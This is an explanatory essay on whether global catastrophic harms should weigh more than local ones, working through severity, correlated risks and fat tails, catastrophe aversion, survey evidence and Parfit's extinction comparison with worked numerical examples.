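# Why global harms may weigh more than local harms: severity, extreme outcomes and quality of knowledge

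## The argument and the terms it uses

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide. The usual examples are large asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Some of these also carry an existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Economists, sociologists, lawyers and risk analysts have long asked whether societies should treat such risks differently from regional floods, epidemics and industrial accidents.

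Many people think global harm weighs more than local harm because it does more damage, is more likely to reach an extreme, and is judged on worse evidence. Local harm is confined to one place or group, leaving the rest of the world able to function and help. Global harm reaches most of the world's people or the systems they all depend on, such as the climate.

### The argument, premise by premise

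1. A global harm is worse than the same total harm spread over separate places and times.
2. Linked harms have a larger chance of an extreme total than unlinked harms.
3. People judge global harms on weaker evidence than local harms.

   *So global harms deserve more weight than past losses suggest.*

4. Only action at global level can reduce some of these risks.

   *So there is a case for global risk governance.*

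Premise 1 concerns severity, meaning how bad a harm is if it happens, counting its extent, depth and duration. It compares harms with the same total, but "the same total harm" has two readings. If the total covers only the immediate losses, the premise is partly a factual claim that a million deaths in one season on every continent lead to more damage afterwards than a million deaths in unconnected disasters over a century. If the total already includes all the later damage, the premise is a pure value judgement, and anyone who simply adds up deaths will reject it. The two readings differ least in cases of ruin, a loss from which a system cannot recover. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the examples of a gambler who has lost his whole fortune and a species that has died out. They argue that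 destroying all of humanity is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because it also removes humanity's future.

Premise 2 is about probability. Harms in different places are dependent when they tend to occur together, either because they share a cause (one drought over several countries) or because they spread (an infection). In a cascade, one failure causes others through the links between them, as happened among financial firms in 2008. Dependence affects the tail, the part of a probability distribution that holds the rare, extreme outcomes. In a fat tail, probability falls so slowly with size that a few events can make up most of the total harm. Taleb and colleagues use wealth as an example of a fat tail, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, and contrast it with body weight, since nobody weighs more than ten average adults.

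Premise 3 is about knowledge. Doctors can estimate the risk of a disease from records of illness and death, which amount to many repetitions of one experiment. Nobody can repeat global carbon dioxide emissions many times to count how often they end badly, so the economists Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Global Environmental Risks*, call most climate-related probabilities unknowable in the classical statistical sense. Deep uncertainty means that the evidence is not enough to estimate probabilities even approximately.

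Even a precise estimate is open to model error, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind it is wrong. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), describes how physicists assessed whether a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States could start a chain reaction that would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. The Brookhaven team put the upper bound on its probability at 1 in 500,000 a year, but other assumptions gave bounds of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion, which differ by a factor of ten million.

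Weak evidence does not by itself make a risk larger, since the truth may be milder or worse than the best guess. Premise 3 therefore supports "more weight" only with a further assumption, either that the errors run mostly in one direction or that caution is right. Parson credits Posner with recognising that scientific uncertainty about climate change widens the range of possible futures at both ends, and usually favours stronger action only if people are averse to risk.

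Premise 4 shifts the question from how much a risk matters to who should deal with it. Protection from a global harm is often a global public good, a benefit, such as the eradication of a disease, that all countries enjoy whether or not they paid for it. A competing principle is subsidiarity, which holds that a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it well. Someone who accepts both ideas has to show, for each risk, that national governments acting alone could not deal with it well.

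### Three distinctions

A harm is damage that occurs, and a risk of harm is the prospect of that damage. In *Living in the world risk society*, the German sociologist Beck (2006) describes risk as the anticipation of catastrophe, not catastrophe itself. Baum (2009), reviewing the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the general definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. Expected loss extends this to many possible outcomes by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results.

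Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, supposes that a tsunami as destructive as the 2004 one in the Indian Ocean comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, so the expected loss is 2,500 deaths a year. He argues that a government should compare the yearly cost of sirens and warning systems with those 2,500 deaths, not with the full 250,000. Beck refuses to reduce risk to probability multiplied by loss. He thinks risk is also a social construction, and that some people have far more power than others to decide what counts as a risk.

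"More likely to be catastrophic" is easy to mistake for "more likely to happen". The chance of an extreme loss has two parts:

P(extreme loss) = P(event) × P(extreme loss, given the event)

A hazard can have a very low probability and a very high severity. According to Parson, asteroids about 10 metres across hit the atmosphere more than once a year and explode at high altitude, while one 10 kilometres across arrives every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people on Earth. Averaged over time, asteroids account for an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. The argument about global harm does not depend on global disasters being frequent, and Baum accordingly describes global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability.

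The probability of a disaster also depends on the period considered. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) gives the example of New Orleans before the flood of 2005. The US Army Corps of Engineers put the chance of such a flood at 0.33 percent a year, which comes to almost 10 percent over thirty years.

A harm has global reach if people all over the world suffer from it, and a global cause if it originates in many parts of the world. The imagined collider accident would begin in one laboratory and affect everyone. Greenhouse gases come from every country and affect every country. A rising sea that drowns one low-lying island has causes all over the world but victims in one place. Beck does not separate reach from cause when he describes global risks as unlimited by location in both their causes and their consequences.

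The distinction affects who has to act. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* concludes from the geographical reach of these risks that no single country can protect its citizens by acting alone. That is true of a country that can only wait for the harm to arrive, but the country that hosts the only dangerous collider could remove the hazard on its own by switching the machine off.

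### Bostrom's grid and the 10 percent threshold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts harms by scope and severity on a grid, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces. Scope runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational (many generations) to pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Bostrom uses "severity" only for the depth of a harm, so the wider sense of severity, which includes extent, depth and duration, covers both of his axes. In an earlier version of the grid with four levels of scope, existential risks occupy the box where scope and severity are both highest, and global catastrophic risks, the broader class, fill four boxes.

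*A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, objects that the scope axis mixes extents in space (personal, local and global) with an extent in time (trans-generational). The objection is sound, because contamination that makes one valley uninhabitable for ten generations is both local and trans-generational, and the grid has no box for that combination. Neither axis measures probability, cause or dependence, so a harm's position on the grid bears on premise 1 but leaves the other premises open.

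The threshold for calling a harm "catastrophic" is a matter of convention. The Global Challenges Foundation notes that some definitions require an event that would kill or seriously harm more than 10 percent of humanity, and doubts that a precise cut-off is possible or meaningful. Grey and Segerie also use about 10 percent, but they count everyone affected and require the harm to be geographically widespread. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, uses a much lower threshold, which Baum reports as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Ten percent of the world's eight billion people is 800 million, eighty times the book's figure for deaths.

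A threshold of this kind is a poor guide to how widely a harm spreads. The Black Death roughly meets it by deaths alone, having killed perhaps a third of Europe, about 10 percent of all people then alive, yet it never reached the Americas. The influenza of 1918 spread around the world but falls short by the same measure, having killed 50 to 100 million people, some 3 to 6 percent of humanity.

### Where the argument comes from

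No single text is canonical. The four premises are a reconstruction from writers in several disciplines who wanted different things from them.

Chichilnisky and Heal begin with medieval English peasants, who held land in scattered strips so that one flood or frost would not take the whole harvest. Scattering works when misfortunes are local and separate. Climate change would affect large numbers of people in the same way, and they describe its risks as poorly understood, collective, irreversible and endogenous, meaning that human action changes the odds. They also connect the dependence between people's risks to ignorance about how many will be harmed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that warming harms 90 percent of the population and a 25 percent chance that it harms half. Each person is then uncertain about how many people will suffer and whether he or she will be among them. Everyone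 shares the first uncertainty, so not knowing the true frequency is itself a collective risk. Their paper thus contains much of the first three premises, but they propose a combination of securities and mutual insurance contracts rather than a global regulator.

Beck describes global risk as de-localized (unbounded in space), incalculable and beyond compensation, because no payment can make up for an irreversible change in the climate. His view is closest to premise 4, since he thinks national politics and the available forms of international cooperation cannot deal adequately with such risks. In a later version of the lecture, *Living in and coping with world risk society*, Beck (2011) wrote that "No nation can cope with its problems alone." But he offers the three features as a description of how people perceive global risks, and he calls it irrelevant whether the world has become objectively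 safer. His account is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, which concerns actual probabilities.

Posner's *Catastrophe* takes the most conventional route to the conclusion. It covers asteroid impacts, the collider accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism, which Parson's review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Thinking about the indeterminate*, groups as events with extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities. Posner holds that all four are likely enough to deserve serious study but get too little attention. He argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle them even when their probabilities can only be roughly bounded, and that it favours doing substantially more. Parson finds the case for more effort persuasive for each risk individually, but judges that it rests on arguments specific to that risk and that Posner applies his common framework thinly and unevenly.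 If Parson is right, the book supports giving extra weight to these four dangers but gives much less support to a general rule about global harm.

Taleb and colleagues come closest to stating the first three premises together. Their two-column table contrasts localized harm, which is recoverable, has independent causes and thin tails, and suits decisions based on past evidence, with systemic ruin, which is irreversible, has interconnected causes and fat tails, and calls for precaution. They also say that society should avoid ruin at all costs, a much stronger demand than giving global harms more weight. The table treats the features in each column as occurring together, but they do not always do so. For example, it lists "evolved" under localized harm and "human-made" under systemic ruin, but a large asteroid is a natural hazard that could cause ruin.

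The subject has since entered official disaster policy. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) to introduce these risks and give guidance on governing and managing them.

### Two worlds with the same expected loss

To separate the size of a risk from how it is distributed, imagine a world of 100 regions with equal populations and a disaster that kills 10 percent of the people in any region it strikes.

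- In world A, each region has its own 1 percent chance of disaster every year, independent of all the others.
- In world B, there is one shared 1 percent chance every year, and the disaster strikes all 100 regions together.

In world A, a strike on one region kills 10 percent of 1 percent of humanity, which is 0.1 percent. With a yearly chance of 1 percent, each region contributes an expected loss of 0.001 percent of world population, and there are 100 regions:

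World A: 100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent of world population a year

In world B, a single event with a 1 percent chance kills 10 percent of everyone:

World B: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent of world population a year

With eight billion people, the expected loss is eight million deaths a year in both worlds, because expected losses add up in the same way whether or not the events are linked. Each inhabitant's chance of dying in a disaster is also the same, one in a thousand a year. The worlds differ only in dependence. In world B, whenever the disaster comes, 800 million people die at once. The example assumes that every probability is known exactly, so it bears on premises 1 and 2 but not on the quality of the evidence.

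## Why a harm that strikes everywhere may be worse than the same harm spread out

Worlds A and B have the same expected loss, but in world B disaster strikes all the regions together. Anyone who thinks world B is worse for that reason must explain why, since the number killed can't be the explanation. Premise 1 can be read as giving either a factual reason, that a worldwide disaster does more damage afterwards, or a moral one, that many deaths together are worse than the same number apart.

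### Damage that rises faster than the shock

One large stone injures a person far more than a series of pebbles with the same total weight. Taleb and colleagues give this example, and add that a fall from ten metres hurts more than ten times as much as a fall from one metre. Mathematicians call such a relation convex, meaning that each extra unit of shock does more damage than the unit before. A simple convex rule makes damage equal to the square of the shock:

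Ten shocks of size 1: 10 × 1² = 10

One shock of size 10: 10² = 100

Taleb and colleagues think nearly everything that lasts responds in this way. Their example is a coffee cup on a table. Millions of small earthquakes happen every year, and if each one damaged the cup in proportion to its strength, the cup would soon fall apart. Since cups survive, small shocks must do them almost no harm, while one large earthquake breaks them.

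This is a good argument about small shocks, but it does not establish how steeply damage rises at the scale of a world catastrophe. Damage must also level off at some point, because a second bomb does little to a city that the first one has razed. Beyond that point, concentrating the shocks does less total damage than spreading them out.

For world B to be worse than world A, the later damage has to depend on how much of humanity the disaster hits at once. Convexity within a single region cannot make world B worse, because a struck region loses 10 percent of its people in either world. Suppose later deaths from hunger, disease and disorder, as a share of humanity, equal five times the square of the share killed that year, where five is an invented number.

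One region struck: 5 × 0.001² = 0.000005, or 40,000 later deaths

All regions struck: 5 × 0.10² = 0.05, or 400 million later deaths

The worldwide disaster is 100 times larger than the regional one and causes 10,000 times as many later deaths. In world A, later deaths average about 80,000 a year because some years bring more than one disaster. In world B, they average four million a year, which is 1 percent of 400 million. Total expected deaths are about 8.1 million a year in world A and 12 million in world B. If later deaths were a fixed proportion of immediate deaths, the two totals would be equal. The factual version of premise 1 therefore depends on showing that something makes damage convex at world scale.

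### Nobody left to send help

A harm that strikes everywhere may be worse partly because it removes outside help. In the summer of 1993 the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded much of the American Midwest. Most of the country was not flooded, so the federal government could pay for relief with taxes from places where farms and factories were working normally. Chichilnisky and Heal, writing that year, mention federal relief for flood victims as an example of compensation after a disaster.

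Covid-19 reached nearly every country in early 2020, and hospitals worldwide needed the same masks, gloves and ventilators within weeks of each other. France and Germany restricted mask exports in March while Italy was asking its European partners for protective equipment, and many other governments imposed similar limits. But infections peaked at different times in different places, which left some room for help. Later that month, German hospitals admitted patients from Italy and France.

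In world A, suppose the struck region loses its whole harvest as well as a tenth of its people. The other 99 regions could feed the survivors for a year by giving up a little under 1 percent of their own harvests. In world B, every region needs food at the same time, and none has a surplus.

People in world B can still help themselves by storing grain in advance, and if the disaster is a disease, one vaccine will serve all 100 regions. World B is worse only to the extent that a region that has lost a tenth of its people cannot recover without outside help, and many societies have recovered from losses of that size.

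Outside help matters much more when the local damage is total. If a disaster instead kills everyone in any region it strikes, the expected loss is still the same in both worlds, now 1 percent of humanity a year. In world A, settlers from neighbouring regions can move into an empty one. Humanity would die out in a single year only if separate disasters struck all 100 regions, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. In world B, humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out every year, so its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

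World B now carries a risk of ruin and world A, for practical purposes, does not. Taleb and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps accepting a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, even if the risk is only one in ten thousand each time. They conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. The mathematics is correct if the risk stays constant, but people can sometimes reduce a risk. If the inhabitants of world B halved the yearly chance of ruin every year, starting from 1 percent, their total risk over all future time would stay below 2 percent.

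### Insurance when all the claims fall due together

Societies also rely on insurance to recover from disasters. According to Chichilnisky and Heal, an insurer can pool risks if there are many of them and they are small, similar and statistically independent. The share of customers who suffer a loss in a given year is then close to the average, so premiums can cover the claims. Pooling stops working when many people suffer losses at once.

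Suppose the 100 regions in each world set up a common fund that can pay four claims in full. In world A, which averages one claim a year, the fund will fall short about once in 300 years, when five or more regions claim in the same year. World B also averages one claim a year, so a premium based on averages would be the same. But its claims arrive 100 at a time, and the fund can pay only 4 percent of what it owes. Covering them all would take a century of premiums, and the disaster could come in the first year.

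Chichilnisky and Heal's proposed combination of securities and mutual insurance is a partial remedy. The securities would pay out only if a particular share of the world's population suffered harm, so they cover uncertainty about how many people a changing climate will hurt. Under the mutual insurance contracts, people who escape harm would compensate those who do not, which covers uncertainty about who will suffer.

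The two economists illustrate the contracts with two countries, each of which does better than the other in one of two possible climates. If the climate that favours the first country has a 10 percent chance of occurring, a fair contract might have that country pay $9 million in that climate and receive $1 million in the other. On average, neither country gains or loses money, and each is partly protected against its bad outcome.

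The scheme works because one country is always better off than the other. When a disaster hurts all regions equally, as in world B, no region can pay the others. Chichilnisky and Heal acknowledge that insurance does not make damage less likely. Nor can insurance money buy food that nobody has grown. Their proposal therefore suits uneven global harms, which climate change may well be, but works poorly for harms that leave every country short of the same things.

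### Whether deaths are worse when they come together

Now suppose the count already includes all the later damage. Austria's deadliest traffic accident, a train accident at Kaprun, killed 155 people. The country mourned for two days, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. In 2010, 552 people died on Austria's roads, but few would call those deaths a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson uses this contrast to ask whether 155 deaths in one accident are morally worse than 155 deaths in a hundred accidents over four months.

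Standard cost-benefit analysis treats a harm that strikes everywhere and the same harm spread out as equal. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) explains that analysts multiply the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum per death, so only the expected number affects the result. The US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million per death when the paper was written. The best-known economic models of climate change also treat the two harms as equal.

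Catastrophe aversion is the contrary attitude. A catastrophe-averse person, comparing two risks with the same expected number of deaths, prefers the one whose death toll varies less. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, was the first to define it formally. If one risk has probability p of causing k deaths and another has probability q of causing m deaths, the first is more catastrophic when

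p × k = q × m, and k is greater than m.

A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Rheinberger and Treich extend the definition to risks with many possible death tolls, and under their definition world B is more catastrophic than world A.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagined three environmental problems. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. The expected loss in each case is 200 lives. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. He is probably right, but his reason concerns what would happen to a country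 after the deaths, so it supports the factual version of premise 1 without helping to answer the moral question.

### Two people and a coin

The moral question is easier to see with just two people. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether Ann and Bob live or die. The table also includes a case that doesn't involve chance.

| | Heads | Tails | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
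| Exactly one dies | Ann dies | Bob dies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shared fate | Both die | Nobody dies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ann is doomed | Ann dies | Ann dies | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A catastrophe-averse person wants to avoid the shared fate because it is the only case in which both Ann and Bob can die. Someone who wants people to end up equally well off prefers the shared fate, since Ann and Bob then live or die together. Someone who cares about equal chances objects only to the last row, where Ann carries the whole risk.

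Stefánsson's version adds that Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. Most people will then want to avoid losing both, but their reason is the effect on patients. Without that effect, the preference for exactly one death is much harder to defend.

Which arrangement seems better also depends on the people involved. The US President and Vice President do not fly together. If each aircraft has a one in a thousand chance of crashing, flying separately cuts the chance of losing both from one in a thousand to one in a million, but almost doubles the chance of losing at least one. The country can bear the loss of one much more easily than the loss of both.

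The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite case in 1968. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that all survive and a one in four chance that all die, and neither outcome leaves any of them bereaved. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. Expected deaths are the same either way, so the family's case differs from that of the two politicians in the effect on the survivors.

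Keeney proved that the wish to avoid catastrophes conflicts with the wish to share risk equally. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, exactly one person dies. If each instead faces an independent 50 percent risk of death, the risk is shared more fairly, but there is a 25 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both die. There is also a 50 percent chance that one dies and a 25 percent chance that neither does.

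The same thing happens in larger groups. When people's risks are independent, the variance of the death toll, a measure of its spread, is the sum of p × (1 − p) over everyone, where p is each person's chance of dying. Keep the expected number of deaths fixed at one and make the two risks more equal:

Risks of 1 and 0: variance 0

Risks of 0.75 and 0.25: variance 0.375

Risks of 0.5 and 0.5: variance 0.5

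If the risks are independent, the variance is largest when they are equal, so anyone who always prefers equal risks must accept a more variable death toll. But in global harms, the risks are not independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say that assuming independence limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to linked risks. Independence matters even for Ann and Bob, because the coin that kills exactly one of them gives both the same risk, but the death toll never varies.

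Worlds A and B are equally fair in the chances people face, because everyone in both has the same one in a thousand risk each year. Outcomes are more equal in world B, where every region loses the same tenth of its people, than in world A, where one region suffers and its neighbours usually escape. Equality of outcomes is therefore a reason to prefer the worldwide disaster, which is the opposite of premise 1. Few people could treat it as the only consideration, since a disaster that killed everyone would be perfectly fair by that standard.

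### What people say they prefer

If most people were catastrophe averse, a government might have a democratic reason to give large disasters extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys on choices between risks to life. Thirteen show a preference for the more catastrophic option when the expected number of deaths is equal, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

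In one of these surveys, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. Asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23 percent wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

The answers change with the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble. When they described the options by how many people would die, 78 percent chose the gamble, in which all 600 might die. When they described the same options by how many would be saved, 72 percent chose the certain result.

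Hammerton and colleagues (1982) reported the clearest opposing finding in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked 118 people whether it is better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain or to expose each of the 100 to an independent one-in-100 risk. Of the 118 people asked, 100 chose the certain loss. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the exercise, 42 of their 53 subjects preferred to share the risk.

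The type of hazard also seems to matter. A survey about nuclear power found catastrophe aversion, but Rheinberger's survey about road accidents found the opposite. People in the road study said they held the authorities accountable for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as acts of chance. Psychologists have also suggested that people's feelings grow more slowly than the number of deaths, so that an accident with 1,000 deaths seems less than ten times as bad as one with 100.

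This is weak evidence about global catastrophes, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Still, the results make it hard to claim that the public already shares the moral version of premise 1. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that most participants do not want regulators to be catastrophe averse about risks to life.

### Counting every death the same

The main objection to catastrophe aversion is that a person who dies loses the same thing however many others die. Suppose a regulator scores an accident with d deaths as d to the power of 1.2, a mild form of catastrophe aversion. An accident that kills 1,000 people then scores about 3,980, while 1,000 accidents that kill one person each score 1,000 together. The 1,000th death in the large accident adds almost 4.8 to the total, while the death of someone who dies alone adds 1. A rescuer who followed this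 scoring and could save only one of these two people would have to choose the one in the large accident, although both would lose as much by dying.

A second difficulty is that a catastrophe-averse government may choose what is worse for every citizen. Suppose the yearly risk of death rises slightly in world A, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.01 in 1,000, and stays at 1 in 1,000 in world B. Everyone who considers only their own safety now prefers world B. A sufficiently catastrophe-averse planner will still choose world A, exposing everyone to a higher risk to avoid many people dying at once. Rheinberger and Treich point out that this conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which a change that everyone prefers is an improvement.

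Defenders can answer that groups, as well as individuals, suffer losses. A language disappears if all its remaining speakers die together, but would survive if the same number of deaths were spread across many language communities. This is a sound reason to count the loss of the language in addition to the deaths, but not for giving global harms in particular more weight. A flood on one island can destroy a small people, while all languages may survive a disaster that kills a tenth of every nation.

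For disasters that leave most of humanity alive, then, the factual version of premise 1 is much stronger than the moral one. Someone who gives every death equal weight can accept all the arguments about convex damage, missing help and failed insurance, because all three problems add deaths and suffering to the total.

### Parfit's comparison

Extinction raises a separate question, because it also prevents all future lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes:

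- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked where the larger difference lies. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, explains that Parfit expected most people to see the larger difference between the first two, because they would think of the individuals who die. Parfit himself thought the difference between the last two was greater, because only extinction removes humanity's whole future.

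A war that killed 99 percent of today's eight billion people would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. The step from peace to that war would therefore cause 99 times as many immediate deaths as the step from that war to extinction. But the second step is the greater loss if we also count the people who would never be born. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, put the time until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable at roughly a billion years. Keeping a population of eight billion steady, with lives of 80 years, would take about 100 million births a year. Over a billion years, that would add up to 10¹⁷ future people, more than ten million for every person now alive.

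How much extinction matters therefore depends almost entirely on whether those people count. Posner valued preventing extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he multiplied an assumed population of 12 billion by $28 million per person, an amount set deliberately high to reflect the horror of extinction. His total leaves out everyone born later, and critics such as Bostrom consider it much too small.

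Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested Parfit's guess about other people on 2,507 participants in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants considered a slightly altered version of Parfit's comparison, with three outcomes that included extinction and near-extinction, and judged which difference between outcomes was greater. They thought that humanity needs to prevent its extinction, but they did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction.

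So Parfit was right about what most people would say. The researchers conclude that an important reason is that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering rather than the long-term consequences. Participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future, which supports this conclusion. Many of them seem to have given the future little thought, or not to have expected it to be especially good, rather than to have rejected Parfit's reason. An opinion survey cannot show whether they ought to value the lives of people who may never exist.

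Philosophers who hold a person-affecting view think that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. They therefore say that people who are never born should not count, or not in the way Parfit counted them. Someone who dies in a war loses the rest of their life, but when people are never born, there is nobody to suffer a loss. On this view, a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99 percent of people because it causes 80 million more deaths, and because of whatever the living lose if nobody carries on their families, projects and traditions.

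Parfit himself raised a well-known difficulty for this view. Suppose a government uses up a resource quickly, and this changes daily life so much that, two centuries later, different people exist than would have existed under a cautious policy. These people are poor, but their lives are worth living, and they would never have been born under the cautious policy. The wasteful policy is therefore worse for none of them. Most people still think it was the wrong choice, which suggests that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

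Some defenders accept this conclusion, others modify the view, and the disagreement is unresolved. Either way, killing eight billion people is worse than any smaller massacre. But whether extinction is slightly worse than a war that kills 99 percent of people, or millions of times worse, depends on how the disagreement is resolved.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Baum and Barrett object that Parfit's argument assumes the surviving 1 percent would quickly rebuild a civilisation like the present one. They distinguish recovery from survival without recovery, in which a smaller and poorer population continues until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If the survivors never recover, most of the value of the future is lost whether a war kills 99 percent of people or everyone, so the difference between the two outcomes is smaller.

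*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) explains why a funder interested mainly in the distant future might still work on disasters that kill hundreds of millions but leave most people alive. Beckstead multiplies the chance of such a disaster by the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from it. If the disaster had a 5 percent chance of occurring this century and recovery failed in 2 percent of cases, the combined chance would be 0.1 percent, equal to an assumed 0.1 percent chance of direct extinction.

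Disaster with survivors: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Direct extinction: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

The long-term risks are equal, even though recovery from the disaster with survivors is almost certain. These numbers are only an illustration. Beckstead gives no exact figures, but he guesses that the two totals are roughly similar for nearly all hazards, except possibly advanced AI. He also thinks recovery is considerably more likely than failure to recover.

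His reasons for doubting recovery at all come mostly from history. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no precedent, and historians disagree about its causes. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that this progress depended on an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without that culture nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers. The historian David Christian thought some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were almost bound to appear eventually. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed scientific culture could end progress for a very long time.

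Past disasters give limited reassurance. The First World War, the Second World War and the influenza of 1918 each killed at most about 5 percent of humanity, and progress continued. Beckstead estimates that the Black Death killed 17 to 45 percent of the world's population, while other writers put the share at about 10 percent. But it came before the period of rapid progress and so could not interrupt it. He compares our position to that of someone who knows little about trees and cannot tell whether a sapling that loses 40 percent of its branches will still grow to full height.

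He also describes how recovery might fail. Innovative science depends on skills that students learn by working with experienced researchers, who live in fairly few places. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall progress for decades. During the stall, another catastrophe might wipe out a weakened humanity, or an authoritarian regime might take power and use advanced technology to keep it permanently. In world A, scientists in unharmed regions could train replacements for the researchers whom one region had lost.

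The argument is speculative, as Beckstead says of parts of it. Because there is no precedent, we have as much reason to doubt that humanity would fail to recover as to doubt that it would recover. Beckstead also quotes an opposing view from Luke Muehlhauser, who thinks that people are adaptable and that enough of them would survive most catastrophes to preserve the species, some in bunkers with stocks of food and medicine. This is a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt permanent decline. Even so, if 1 percent of humanity survived, that would be 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany, and they would inherit libraries, tools and domesticated crops that their ancestors lacked.

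If long-term effects count, they may count for small harms too. Baum and Barrett compare saving one life for certain with a one in ten billion chance of preventing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that chance saves 0.8 lives on average if only the present population matters, so saving the one person is slightly better. If future generations matter too, the chance of preventing extinction seems vastly more valuable. But the person saved may also have descendants or make discoveries that affect the distant future, and Baum and Barrett consider the comparison unresolved. The long-term argument gives global harms more weight only if they are much more likely than local ones to change humanity's course permanently.

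## How links between places change the chance of extreme losses

According to premise 2, linked harms are more likely than unlinked harms to reach an extreme total. Comparing worlds A and B tests this exactly, because every region faces a 1 percent risk in both and only the links differ. Suppose a year counts as extreme when disaster strikes at least ten of the 100 regions, killing at least 1 percent of humanity, or 80 million people.

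In world A, the chance that disaster strikes exactly k regions in a year is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k regions out of 100. Adding the results for every k from ten upwards gives about 0.00000008, or 8 in 100 million. In world B the chance is 1 in 100, since the shared disaster always strikes more than ten regions. An extreme year is therefore about 130,000 times as likely in world B, although the expected loss is the same.

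World B also escapes disaster altogether in 99 years out of 100, compared with 37 in world A. Disaster strikes two or more regions in 26 years out of 100 in world A, but in only 1 in world B. Links make moderately bad years less likely and both very good and very bad years more likely, so premise 2 is true only if "extreme" means far above the average.

### Why independent harms average out

World A resembles an insurer's pool of independent customers, in which the share that suffers stays close to the average. Links weaken this effect, and a formula shows by how much. Let r be the correlation between any two regions, which is 0 if their risks are independent and 1 if disaster always strikes both or neither. For n regions, the standard deviation of the share that suffers (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is

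√(0.01 × 0.99) × √((1 − r)/n + r)

If the risks are independent, this comes to 1 percentage point for 100 regions and 0.1 for 10,000. If r is only 0.1, it comes to 3.3 points for 100 regions and 3.1 for 10,000. Adding regions shrinks the term (1 − r)/n but leaves the other term, r, unchanged, so spreading risk over more places does little good when even a weak link connects them all.

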